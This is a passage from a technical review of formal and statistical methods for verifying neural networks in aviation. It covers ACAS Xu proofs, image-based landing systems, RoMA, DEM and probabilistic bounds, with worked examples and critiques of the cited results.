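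SYSAI's map of brightness and contrast can give a probability of failure only when combined with data on how often a camera develops each fault and how severely. In VerifAI's simulations, 45% of runs broke the centreline rule, but that rate applies only to the mixture of weather, times and starting positions in the Scenic program. For ACAS X, Lee and colleagues cite large simulation studies of a single later version. Its probability of a near mid-air collision was $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$ per encounter on one set of encounters and $1.9 \times 10^{-2}$ on another, over 100 times higher.

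The share of searches that find a failure is not a probability of failure either. Tree search found near collisions in 18% of its two-aircraft encounters, about a thousand times the lower of those two rates. The version and possibly the simulation settings differed, but the figure is high mainly because each search had 2,000 attempts to make one encounter go wrong.

Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. The total probability of failure can be much higher. If the most likely sequence has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and a million others are almost as likely, the total is close to 1%. For continuous disturbances, the reported figure is a probability density, whose value depends on the units, so Lee and colleagues use it only to compare sequences.

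The failures can still help to estimate a probability. Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI to adapt the sampling towards failures over about 1,200 runs. The resulting distribution eventually placed about 79% of the probability on starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 m. The team used this distribution to generate training images, but it could also be mixed with the operational distribution and used as a proposal for importance sampling.

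## What can be proved from the network's weights?

A formal proof can rule out even a failure region too small for random tests to hit, because it covers every input in a defined set. It is therefore the standard against which to measure a statistical claim. If a network provably meets its requirement under every condition in a set $S$, then

$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \Pr(\mathbf{x} \notin S)$$

however badly the network behaves outside $S$. To meet Xwing's limit of $10^{-4}$ per approach in this way, $S$ would have to contain all but one approach in 10,000. Showing that from flight records takes about 30,000 approaches without an exception, as many as a plain test of the detector. But the records could come from any aircraft flying the same operations, and they would still count after the developers retrained the network.

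### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLU nodes:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

The requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The other node's output has the same range. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, which does not prove the requirement.

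The requirement is still true. Interval arithmetic adds the highest value of one node to the highest value of the other, although the two can never occur together. Splitting the inputs into two cases avoids this. Where $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second node outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. Where $x_1 < x_2$, the first node outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so $y$ is again at most 1. The two cases cover every possible input, which proves the requirement.

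Each split decides whether a ReLU is on or off. Once every ReLU is decided, the network is a linear formula, and its maximum is easy to find. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so ten can lead to up to 1,024 cases and thirty to about a billion. The example needed only one split for two nodes because deciding one also decided the other. In general the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method can avoid exponential growth on every network.

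The size of the input set matters as well as the size of the network. If $x_1$ is between 0.6 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 0.4, the first node is always on and the second always off. Interval arithmetic then finds the exact range of $y$, from 0.2 to 1, without any split.

Better bounds also save splits. Many tools bound each ReLU by a straight line instead of a fixed number. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is never above the line $(z+1)/2$, so

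$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1$$

The inputs cancel, so the proof needs no split. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up from layer to layer, so the tools still have to split, though less often.

An incomplete verifier stops once it has computed its bounds. If the bound is too high, as with the 2 above, nobody knows whether the requirement is false or the bound is just loose. A complete verifier keeps going until it finds either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. One such tool is Venus, which Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, applied to two Boeing systems. Venus translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input $z$ between −1 and 1 and output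 $a$, the constraints are

$$a \ge 0, \quad a \ge z, \quad a \le z + 1 - \delta, \quad a \le \delta, \quad \delta \in \{0, 1\}$$

The constraints force $a = z$ when $\delta = 1$ and $a = 0$ when $\delta = 0$. A solver then searches for inputs and on-off settings that give $y > 1.5$. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the requirement holds.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

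The 2017 Reluplex study was the first to prove properties of networks of this size for a real aircraft system. Reluplex adapts the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints. It lets the ReLU constraints fail temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node only after repairing it repeatedly.

Each property is a set of ranges for the inputs and a condition on the scores. ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property covers an intruder at least 55,948 feet away that flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The score for "clear of conflict" must then stay below a fixed limit.

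| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the proofs |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
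| Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| Six further properties, each for a single network | 6 | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 timed out | 5 to 50 hours each |

The 41 proofs in the top row took about 1.5 million splits, or 37,000 per network. This is far fewer than the $2^{300}$ possible on-off patterns, so the worst case greatly overstates the actual work. In the 35 counterexamples, a network gives "clear of conflict" the worst score for a distant, slow intruder and so orders an unnecessary turn, which is a nuisance but not in itself a collision. The refuted single-network property concerned an intruder with a large vertical separation. After advising a weak left turn, the network should have advised either the same turn or "clear of conflict", but for some input it did neither.

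These times are now out of date. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, turned the ten properties into 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each, and by 2022 the leading tools answered almost all of them. That year's competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its queries ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values slightly, so the number of parameters alone is a poor measure of how hard a proof will be.

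### From one advisory to a whole encounter

A network can give sensible advice at each instant and still steer the aircraft into a collision over the next minute. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues therefore proved properties of the closed loop in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. They used the five ACAS Xu networks for aircraft at the same altitude, where the previous advisory determines which network computes the next one.

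The calculation moves a set of possible aircraft positions forward in two-second steps. At each step, it computes every score the network could produce for that set and, from those scores, every possible advisory. If two advisories are possible, the set splits in two, and the tool must record which part received which advisory. In the paper's example, where every set allows two advisories, keeping this record leaves 512 sets after ten steps, whereas combining every set with every advisory would produce 781,250.

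The researchers defined ten encounters, including a head-on approach, overtaking from behind and several approaches from the side. In all but the head-on case, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, as altitude rules normally ensure. The controlled aircraft could start anywhere in a rectangle 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet long. The tools NNV and nnenum each proved that it avoids a near mid-air collision in all ten encounters. An earlier method based on intervals had proved safety for only 75% of the starting area when the intruder came from the side.

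On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV took 39 hours, a factor of about 800. The paper's conclusion gives the difference as about four orders of magnitude, which does not match the times it reports. Part of nnenum's speed comes from simulating the aircraft's motion numerically and fitting a linear approximation to it, so its proof covers the motion only approximately. NNV computes bounds that contain the motion and can also cover the time between steps. In the head-on case, the aircraft close by 2,400 feet in two seconds, almost five times the 500-foot limit, so checking only at the steps requires a wide margin. The researchers report that the aircraft stayed much farther apart than the limit in all ten encounters.

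In the 172 seconds nnenum needs for its proof, a computer could instead run about 520,000 simulations of the same encounter. If none ended in a near collision, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be about 6 in a million. That is a good result for three minutes of computing, and it would not require access to the weights. The proof shows that no starting point in the rectangle leads to a near collision, so the failure probability there is zero however often each point occurs.

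Both results depend on the same simplified encounter, in which the two aircraft fly at constant speed and altitude, the intruder never turns, and the network receives the exact positions. Katz and colleagues explain that in the real system, errors in the measured bearing persist over time, and ACAS X represents the uncertain state of an encounter with a set of weighted samples. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not claim to cover all encounters, and they leave climbing and descending aircraft to later work.

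### Venus on two Boeing networks

The two systems in the Venus study show how much harder it is to verify networks that process images. One network decides whether an aircraft should abandon a landing because a vehicle may be in its way. It has 256 ReLUs, and its eight inputs describe the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and the vehicle. The other network classifies obstacles in colour images of 255 × 255 pixels and has roughly 100,000 nodes.

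The landing network outputs a collision probability, and the system rejects the landing if this probability exceeds 0.75. Venus cannot handle the sigmoid, the curved function that produces the probability, so the researchers applied the threshold to the sigmoid's input instead, where 0.75 corresponds to $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$. They took 50 situations that led to a collision in simulation and 50 that did not, all of which the network had classified correctly. For each situation, Venus checked whether changing every input by up to $\epsilon$ could reverse the decision.

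For the 50 safe situations, the verifier proved that no change up to $\epsilon = 1.5$, the largest tested, would trigger a rejection. For the 50 collision situations, it proved that 48 decisions would not change at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 45 would not change at $\epsilon = 1.5$, and it found counterexamples for the rest. When only one input could change, by up to 1, the intruder's speed caused three reversals and each of the other inputs caused one. Each query took less than a second.

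A counterexample here may not be a mistake. Kouvaros and colleagues explain that if the intruder drives more slowly, the collision may no longer happen, and the network would be right to continue the landing. Their property assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout the neighbourhood of each situation, which is questionable when the inputs are positions and speeds. Running the simulator at each counterexample would show which ones are real errors.

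The image network was too large for Venus at first. Each node in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the layer before it, so the researchers were able to shorten the encoding. They then picked 20 correctly classified images at random, allowed every pixel value to change by up to $\epsilon$, and limited verification to two hours per image.

| Largest change per pixel value | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
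|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ordinary 8-bit camera records them in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. Changes of 0.0001 and 0.001 are smaller than one step, so the original is the only image in those neighbourhoods that such a camera can record. For these images, running the network once on the original would establish as much as a proof. Only the bottom row allows a change the camera could record, of up to two steps, and Venus proved nothing for that row. In one counterexample, the network no longer recognised a vehicle and reported a novel object.

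Extending even the top row's result to other images again requires statistics. Proving the property for all 20 of 20 random images gives a 95% upper bound of 14% on the share of images for which it fails. The property also shows only that the network's answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be just as stable as a correct one. The researchers chose only images that the network had classified correctly, while its overall error rate was about 30%.

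### Certified positions from a camera image

A different kind of proof starts from geometry instead of a labelled image. Runway markings have standard dimensions, so a formula can predict how they should appear in a camera image from any position. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) works backwards from a given image to find every position from which the camera could have taken it. The method uses no trained network, but its bound propagation comes from network verification.

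Before the flight, the method divides the possible camera poses, each consisting of three coordinates and three angles, into thousands of boxes. For each box, it computes all the pixels that the markings could light up from any pose in the box. During the approach, it discards every box whose computed pixels are inconsistent with the actual picture. It then shrinks the remaining boxes, using the fact that each corner of a marking must lie on a lit pixel. If the model of the camera is right, the true pose is certain to be in one of the shrunken boxes.

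In a simulated landing with the runway number "30" as the target, this first filter reduced 5,979 boxes to about 42. After shrinking, the remaining set took up 0.16% of the original volume on average, and it contained the true pose in all 100 trials. A pose has six dimensions, so if each shrinks equally, this still leaves about a third of the original range in each. The calculation took almost three seconds per image, though the researchers expect a more efficient implementation to reduce this. On 138 real images of a road sign, the set also contained the true pose every time.

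Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, keep a trained network and compute a limit on its error. They write the camera itself as a network with fixed weights. To decide whether a pixel lies inside a marking, this camera network computes one number $c_i$ for each edge, whose sign shows on which side of the edge the pixel lies. The pixel is inside if all the signs agree, which is the case exactly when

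$$\sum_i |c_i| = \left|\sum_i c_i\right|$$

It computes each absolute value as $\mathrm{ReLU}(c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-c)$, the same pair of nodes as in the worked example.

The team tests the trained network on a grid of poses and extends the result to the poses in between:

$$\text{error} \le (\delta + \eta)(L_{\text{cam}} L_{\text{net}} + 1) + \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error on the grid and $\eta$ is the grid spacing. $L_{\text{cam}}$ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, $L_{\text{net}}$ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image, and $\delta$ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. The camera and the target determine $L_{\text{cam}}$. Both $L_{\text{net}}$ and $\epsilon$ depend on the trained weights, and the researchers kept $L_{\text{net}}$ small during training.

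For a model of runway markings 30 cm long, seen from 1.2 to 4 m away, the largest error on the grid was 1,963 mm and the certified limit was 2,033 mm. The proof adds only 70 mm to the largest measured error, so it extends well to the poses between grid points. But an error limit of about 2 m at a distance of at most 4 m is far too loose for landing. The median error was 128 mm. The best conventional geometric method had a median error of 23 mm, but it returned no usable answer for about 11% of the poses.

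The constant $L_{\text{cam}}$ is a weak point in the argument. A pixel in a black-and-white image is either on or off, so an arbitrarily small movement can switch it, and no finite rate of change describes that jump. Santa Cruz and colleagues nevertheless use $L_{\text{cam}} = 1$. A sound version would bound the number of pixels that can change within one grid cell. Even 10,000 changed pixels would contribute only about 40 mm, compared with 20 mm in the published calculation, so the flaw probably makes little practical difference. The researchers also set $\delta$ to zero without proof, because they found no two sampled grid poses with identical images.

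Both methods assume an ideal pinhole camera and a flat target of known shape that is fully in view. The image must be purely black and white, with a limited number of wrong pixels. Ladner and colleagues also assume that the pixels along the target's edges are never missing, because they use an event camera, which records changes in brightness and is good at detecting edges. Fog or snow on the runway number breaks these assumptions.

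### Requirements that nobody can write down

For collision avoidance, an engineer can write a useful requirement in a few lines because the network's inputs are distance, angle and speed. A runway detector must find the runway in every picture that contains one. Stating that requirement mathematically would take a formula over 200,000 pixel values that separates pictures with a runway from pictures without. Such a formula could replace the network, but none is known.

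Local stability, the property in the Venus study, avoids the problem by taking the correct answer from a labelled image, so it covers only small neighbourhoods of images that someone has already collected. The geometric methods define what a runway looks like, but only as white shapes on an empty background. Another approach trains a second network to generate the images and proves properties of the two networks together, so the result depends on the quality of the generator.

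Collision avoidance has a milder form of the same difficulty. The ten Reluplex properties cover selected situations, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice elsewhere. But the closed-loop requirement, never to come within 500 feet of another aircraft, is short and complete. The range of encounters that the tools can handle limits the proofs.

### Why a pixel limit does not describe weather

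Stability proofs usually let every pixel change independently by up to $\epsilon$. Weather changes many pixels together, and by much more. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel value $I$ with the brightness $A$ of the fog:

$$I' = t\,I + (1-t)\,A$$

If 80% of the light gets through ($t = 0.8$) and the fog is white ($A = 1$), a black pixel rises from 0 to 0.2. This is 20 times the largest change in the Venus study, and no proof succeeded even at that smaller size. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.2 would include the fog, but also many patterns that no weather produces, some of which could erase a faint runway or make grass look like one. The property would probably be false for any detector, and we would learn nothing about fog from its counterexamples.

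A better property describes the fog directly. For a fixed image, the formula is linear in $t$, so it can serve as an extra layer in front of the network with $t$ as the only input. A verifier then has to cover a line of images instead of a box with 200,000 dimensions. Kouvaros and colleagues point to similar research on saturation and contrast. However, the proof covers only the images the formula produces, and real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If 80% of the light gets through from 500 m away, only 64% does from 1,000 m. A realistic formula therefore needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Rain on the lens and the shadow of a wing would each need a different formula.

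### The arithmetic on board

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but an aircraft's computer rounds after every operation. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting before adding gives 1. The same weights can therefore produce different outputs on two processors that add in different orders, and rounding the weights before installation changes the outputs further.

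A proof still holds after rounding if it leaves enough margin. In the two-node example, rounding both inputs to the nearest quarter changes $y$ by at most 0.25. The proved maximum of 1 is 0.5 below the limit, so the requirement still holds. But a choice between advisories does not have such a margin at every input. At some inputs two scores are equal, and the smallest rounding error determines which advisory the network selects.

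The two tools in the closed-loop study show the effect. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran 1,000 random simulations of each encounter in both. In eight of the ten encounters, the aircraft's sideways position differed between the tools by less than a foot. With the intruder directly behind, it differed by an average of 243 feet and a maximum of 1,100, and at one step the two simulations produced different advisories. The researchers suspect the cause is different equation solvers or small differences in how each tool models the aircraft. Both tools still proved that the aircraft stays safe, because it kept well clear of the intruder even though the choice between advisories was close.

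Engineers can also verify the rounded network itself, but the proof then has to follow the exact order of operations on the aircraft's processor.

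## How likely is a wrong output when the input varies slightly?

A stability proof fails if even one input in the region gets a different answer, as happened with half of the obstacle images at the largest pixel change in the Venus study. A single such input doesn't show whether the wrong answers fill half the region or a billionth of it, and aviation requirements limit probabilities. Researchers therefore also calculate how likely a wrong output is for a random input from the region. Black-box methods estimate this probability from samples, and white-box methods calculate or bound it from the weights.

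Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, define the local robustness probability of a classifier around an input $x_0$ as

$$\mathrm{plr}(x_0) = \Pr_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\left[\,\text{label}(x) = \text{label}(x_0)\ \text{ or }\ c(x) < \delta\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a random input in which each number is within $\epsilon$ of the corresponding number in $x_0$, and $c(x)$ is the network's highest confidence score. A changed label counts as a failure only if its confidence is at least $\delta$, for example 60%, because a system should warn its operator when confidence is low.

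The two-node network from the previous section, which computes $y = |x_1 - x_2|$ for inputs between 0 and 1, shows how the methods differ. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and any $y$ above 0.5 is wrong. The wrong inputs form two triangles in opposite corners of the unit square of possible inputs, each with an area of 0.125, so the probability of a wrong output is exactly 0.25.

### Counting wrong outputs

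If 250 of 1,000 random inputs give wrong outputs, a tester would estimate the probability of a wrong output as 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.014 and a 95% upper bound of about 0.27 from the binomial formula. The samples are independent, unlike frames from a flight video, because the tester draws them from a known distribution. Each sample takes one run of the network and no flight simulation. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) ran a small six-input network on $10^{10}$ random inputs in about three minutes. If none of that many outputs were wrong, the 95% upper bound would be $3 \times 10^{-10}$.

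This is much slower for larger networks. Webb and colleagues needed an hour to run 5 million samples through an image classifier with about two million parameters, and that many samples can't give a bound lower than $6 \times 10^{-7}$.

### Multi-level splitting

Multi-level splitting estimates the probability of rarer failures by expressing it as a product of larger probabilities. It requires a measure of how close an output is to being wrong, such as the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one.

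In the two-node network, $y$ can be the score. Suppose only outputs above 0.99 are wrong, and they occur with probability $10^{-4}$. The method draws 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 1,000 with the highest outputs, which lie above about 0.68. It copies these inputs until there are 10,000 again and moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the output below 0.68. The top 1,000 outputs now lie above 0.90. Repeating the procedure from each new threshold gives thresholds of 0.97 and then 0.99. A tenth of the inputs pass each of the four thresholds, so the estimated probability of a wrong output is $0.1^4 = 10^{-4}$.

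Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on their small network, which predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact tools had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail. Multi-level splitting found a counterexample for all 172 in about three seconds per property, while plain sampling with $10^{10}$ inputs missed 8. For the larger classifier, multi-level splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, and its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling where both methods were feasible.

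Webb and colleagues used 1,000 random steps for each of 10,000 samples, so each level takes about 10 million runs of the network. For a failure probability of $10^{-4}$, plain sampling would reach the same accuracy as splitting with about 3 million runs in total. At $10^{-9}$, splitting needs less than a thousandth as many runs as plain sampling.

The method also assumes that scores rise as inputs get closer to a failure. If inputs with ordinary scores surround a narrow group of inputs that cause wrong outputs, nothing guides the samples toward that group and they may move elsewhere. The algorithm stops and reports zero when its estimate falls below a chosen minimum, so a zero is neither a proof that failures are absent nor a confidence bound on their probability.

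### RoMA and the fitted tail

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) needs far fewer samples because it extrapolates from scores that are not failures. It has four steps:

1. Draw about 1,000 random inputs from the region and record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label.
2. Check with the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to extreme values, whether these scores fit a normal distribution.
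3. If they don't, apply the Box–Cox transformation, $(x^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$, with $\lambda$ chosen to make the scores as normal as possible, and test again. If the test still fails, report no result.
4. Calculate how many standard deviations the threshold $\delta$ lies above the mean, and read the failure probability from the tail of the normal curve.

Levy and Katz analyze two images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For one image, the scores are already normally distributed, with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and they report a robustness of 95.91%. Fitting a normal distribution adds little here, because about 400 of their 10,000 samples would be above the threshold and a tester could count them.

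For the other image, the transformation with $\lambda = 0.534$ gives a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The threshold becomes −0.447, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, about one input in 10,000 falls beyond that point. The paper's figure of 99.98% corresponds to one in 5,000.

Without the transformation, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores. With it, RoMA returned a result for 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another. Robustness also varied between classes. The average failure probability was 2.9% for inputs close to images of cats and 0.6% for inputs close to images of trucks, so an average over all classes can be much lower than the failure probability of the least robust class.

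The Anderson–Darling test can only check the fit where there are samples, so Levy and Katz go too far when they say it guarantees the soundness of the result. Suppose the highest score for a wrong label is normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, except in one ten-thousandth of the region, where the network is 90% confident in a wrong label. A thousand samples have a 90% chance of missing that part. The remaining scores would usually pass the test, and RoMA would report a failure probability of about $10^{-9}$, although the true value is $10^{-4}$. Counting the failures in the same samples gives an upper bound of 0.003, which is looser but correct.

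*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, a white-box algorithm that measures the violating share of the input region. The two methods agreed to within 1% wherever Exact Count finished. But about 9,600 random samples are enough to estimate any probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and an ACAS Xu network can process that many in well under a second. Agreement to within 1% is also almost no evidence that RoMA is accurate for probabilities of $10^{-4}$ or lower, where its fitted tail would save the most work.

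### DEM: checking one answer at a time

*DEM* (Katz, Levy et al., 2024) uses the same kind of sampling while the system is operating. Its tool, the DNN Enable Monitor, checks whether each of a classifier's answers can be trusted instead of certifying the whole network. It targets adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. A correct answer should stay the same under small random changes to the input, but an adversarial input probably lies in a small region of wrong answers, so many nearby inputs get a different label.

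DEM changes each input in 1,000 random ways and counts how often the label stays the same. If the count exceeds a threshold, DEM accepts the answer; otherwise, it flags it for a human expert. DEM does not fit a normal curve, so it avoids RoMA's problem with the tail.

Calibration sets the size of the random changes and the threshold separately for each class. The researchers took correctly classified images and made adversarial versions with a standard attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.5%. They then tried change sizes from 0.1% to 15% with every possible threshold, and kept the pair that best separated the original images from the adversarial ones, giving more than twice as much weight to catching an adversarial image as to accepting a correct one. The monitor itself needs only black-box access, but this calibration is white-box because the attack uses the network's gradients.

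The test networks were two CIFAR-10 classifiers, not aircraft systems. The table gives results for one of them, a ResNet, and for LID, a competing white-box detector that uses the activity of the network's nodes.

| Class | Correct images accepted, DEM | Adversarial images flagged, DEM | Correct images accepted, LID | Adversarial images flagged, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% | 99% | 76% | 54% |
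| Ship | 88% | 96% | 79% | 57% |
| Airplane | 63% | 92% | 81% | 54% |
| Cat | 51% | 91% | 74% | 52% |

DEM flagged more adversarial images than LID in every class on both networks. But it also rejected more correct images in 15 of the 20 combinations of class and network, so part of its advantage comes from a stricter threshold. Katz and colleagues say the overall results don't meet aerospace certification standards, although they consider the results for some classes good enough.

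Another version has two thresholds and labels the cases between them "unknown", so an expert needs to examine only those. The researchers wanted at least 85% of accepted images to be correct and at least 80% of rejected ones to be adversarial. By their rounded figures, DEM met 27 of the 40 targets.

These precision figures assume equal numbers of correct and adversarial images. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, even the frog detector raises about ten false alarms for every adversarial image it catches. DEM takes less than 0.003 seconds per image, which is fast enough for a landing, but no human expert could review the flagged images in time. An autonomous aircraft would need an automatic fallback, and with the cat detector it would use the fallback for about half of its correct images.

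Katz and colleagues also excluded from the evaluation every test image that the networks misclassified without an attack, about 12% for the ResNet and 16% for the other network. A network that consistently mistakes a taxiway for a runway may give the same wrong answer for all 1,000 variations, and DEM would then accept that answer.

### RoMA as a regulatory test

Levy and Perl (2026) propose regulating AI like aviation, with RoMA as the test a system must pass. The authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes the system must tolerate. The developer then runs RoMA around randomly chosen images. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method by combining the results into a score for each class, with a bound on the statistical error.

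The authority would also divide the permitted risk among different kinds of disturbance:

$$P_{\text{total}} \approx \sum_i \omega_i\, P(\text{failure} \mid \epsilon_i)$$

The weight $\omega_i$ is how often disturbance $i$ occurs. If glare affects 1% of images and causes a wrong answer in one of every 1,000 affected images, it contributes $10^{-5}$ to the total. This weighting is a sensible way to connect local results to operation, and it makes the assumed frequencies explicit.

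Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's emergency braking camera and a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, but they report no measurements. Hoeffding's inequality, already computationally demanding for an error of $10^{-4}$, would need about $2 \times 10^{18}$ images for an error of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence, each with its own set of random changes. It also accounts only for the variation between images, not for the error in each fitted tail. RoMA's result is a probability per image, so the hourly limit would first have to be converted into an even lower limit per image.

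Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and so certify an unsafe system. If the scores aren't normally distributed, they suggest narrowing the range of changes until they are, and marking the rest of the range as uncertified. That keeps the statistics valid, but the aircraft may still meet the changes left out.

### Bounding the probability by splitting the region

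White-box methods can bound the probability of a wrong output without sampling. They divide the input region into boxes and compute the range of outputs for each one. They count a box as safe if every output is acceptable, add the box's probability to the failure probability if every output is wrong, and split any undecided box again.

For the two-node network, 16 equal squares give a first bound on the failure probability. Interval arithmetic shows that 10 of them are safe and that 2 contain only wrong outputs, apart from a single corner point, but it leaves the other 4 undecided. The failure probability therefore lies between 2/16 (0.125) and 6/16 (0.375). Splitting the undecided squares narrows this range to between 0.1875 and 0.3125, and each further round halves its width. After eight rounds of splitting, the width is below 0.001, and the method has examined about 4,100 squares. Sampling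 would need about 3 million runs to give a 95% confidence interval of the same width, which would still have a 5% chance of missing the true probability.

The advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The undecided boxes lie along the boundary between right and wrong outputs, which is a line for two inputs but a four-dimensional surface for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. If all boxes are the same size, making the gap ten times narrower takes about ten times as many boxes for two inputs and 10,000 times as many for five. Sampling needs 100 times as many runs regardless of the number of inputs. Good tools avoid some of the growth in boxes by splitting only where it helps most.

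*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes bounds on the probability of a wrong output, using modern bound propagation on many boxes of inputs in parallel. Its tool solved a set of robustness questions about ACAS Xu in 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. The bounds hold with certainty, and the inputs don't have to be equally likely.

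Exact Count also splits the region, but continues until it has the exact share of violating inputs. Levy and colleagues report that it failed to finish some ACAS Xu cases within 24 hours, whereas RoMA took under 16 minutes. They conclude that statistical methods scale much better than exact ones. That is surely right for large networks. For ACAS Xu, the comparison reflects the limits of Exact Count more than those of exact methods in general, since certification requires only knowing whether the probability is below a limit, and a method can stop as soon as its bounds show this. Boetius and colleagues asked different questions about these networks, so their 21 seconds isn't directly comparable with either time.

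### Passing a distribution through the layers

For the two-node network, an even shorter solution is to split the inputs into the two cases from the earlier proof, $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 < x_2$. Each case contains one of the triangles of wrong inputs, so these two pieces give the exact answer of 0.25 without any boxes.

Star sets apply this idea to larger networks. *NNV3* (2026), the latest version of the NNV verification tool, defines a star set as

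$$\Theta = \left\{\, x = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i v_i \;:\; P\alpha \le q \,\right\}$$

A star set contains the points $c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, where $c is the centre, the $v_i$ are directions, and the coefficients $\alpha_i$ satisfy linear constraints. A layer's weights change only the centre and the directions. A ReLU that may be on or off splits the set in two and adds one constraint to each part. *NNV* (2020) credits its speed over older polyhedron methods to the ease of these two operations.

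A probabilistic star set also gives the coefficients $\alpha$ a probability distribution. The coefficients mean the same thing at every layer, so each final piece corresponds to a known part of the input region. The method restricts each final piece to wrong outputs, calculates the probability of each resulting piece, and adds up these probabilities. In the example, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the two inputs, and the resulting pieces are the two triangles.

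The obstacle is that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of nodes, as Tran and Xiang note. Calculating the probability of a piece with many dimensions is also difficult, so a tool may need to sample or approximate at the last step.

PROVEN, a method from 2019, avoids handling the pieces separately by enclosing the whole network between two linear functions of the input, whose distributions are much easier to handle. For the two-node network, the lower function can be $x_1 - x_2$, which exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.125. The upper function from the previous section is the constant 1, which always exceeds 0.5. The failure probability is therefore between 0.125 and 1, a range that is correct but too wide to be useful until the method splits the region.

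Linear bounds do better on images with random noise than in the worst case. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and a change in any pixel changes a wrong label's lead over the right one by 0.01 times as much. If every pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$, the lead can grow by up to $100\epsilon$. If the changes are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel, and the lead grows by more than $4.3\epsilon$ with a probability of at most $10^{-4}$. The same margin between the labels can therefore tolerate noise about 23 times stronger if a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ is acceptable.

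PROVEN and RoMA both concern random inputs, although Levy and Katz object that methods like PROVEN focus on worst-case behaviour and may therefore be inadequate for certification, for which they consider the average case more realistic. A certification limit calls for an upper bound. A regulator may reject a good network if that bound is loose, but may accept a bad one if relying on a fitted distribution that underestimates the probability of rare errors.

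### How large a network can be

Calculating the probability of failure is harder than proving that there are no failures, because the calculation must account for every counterexample, while an attempted proof can stop at the first. Boetius and colleagues describe the problem as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Levy and colleagues consider Exact Count practical only for networks like those of ACAS Xu, with around 300 nodes.

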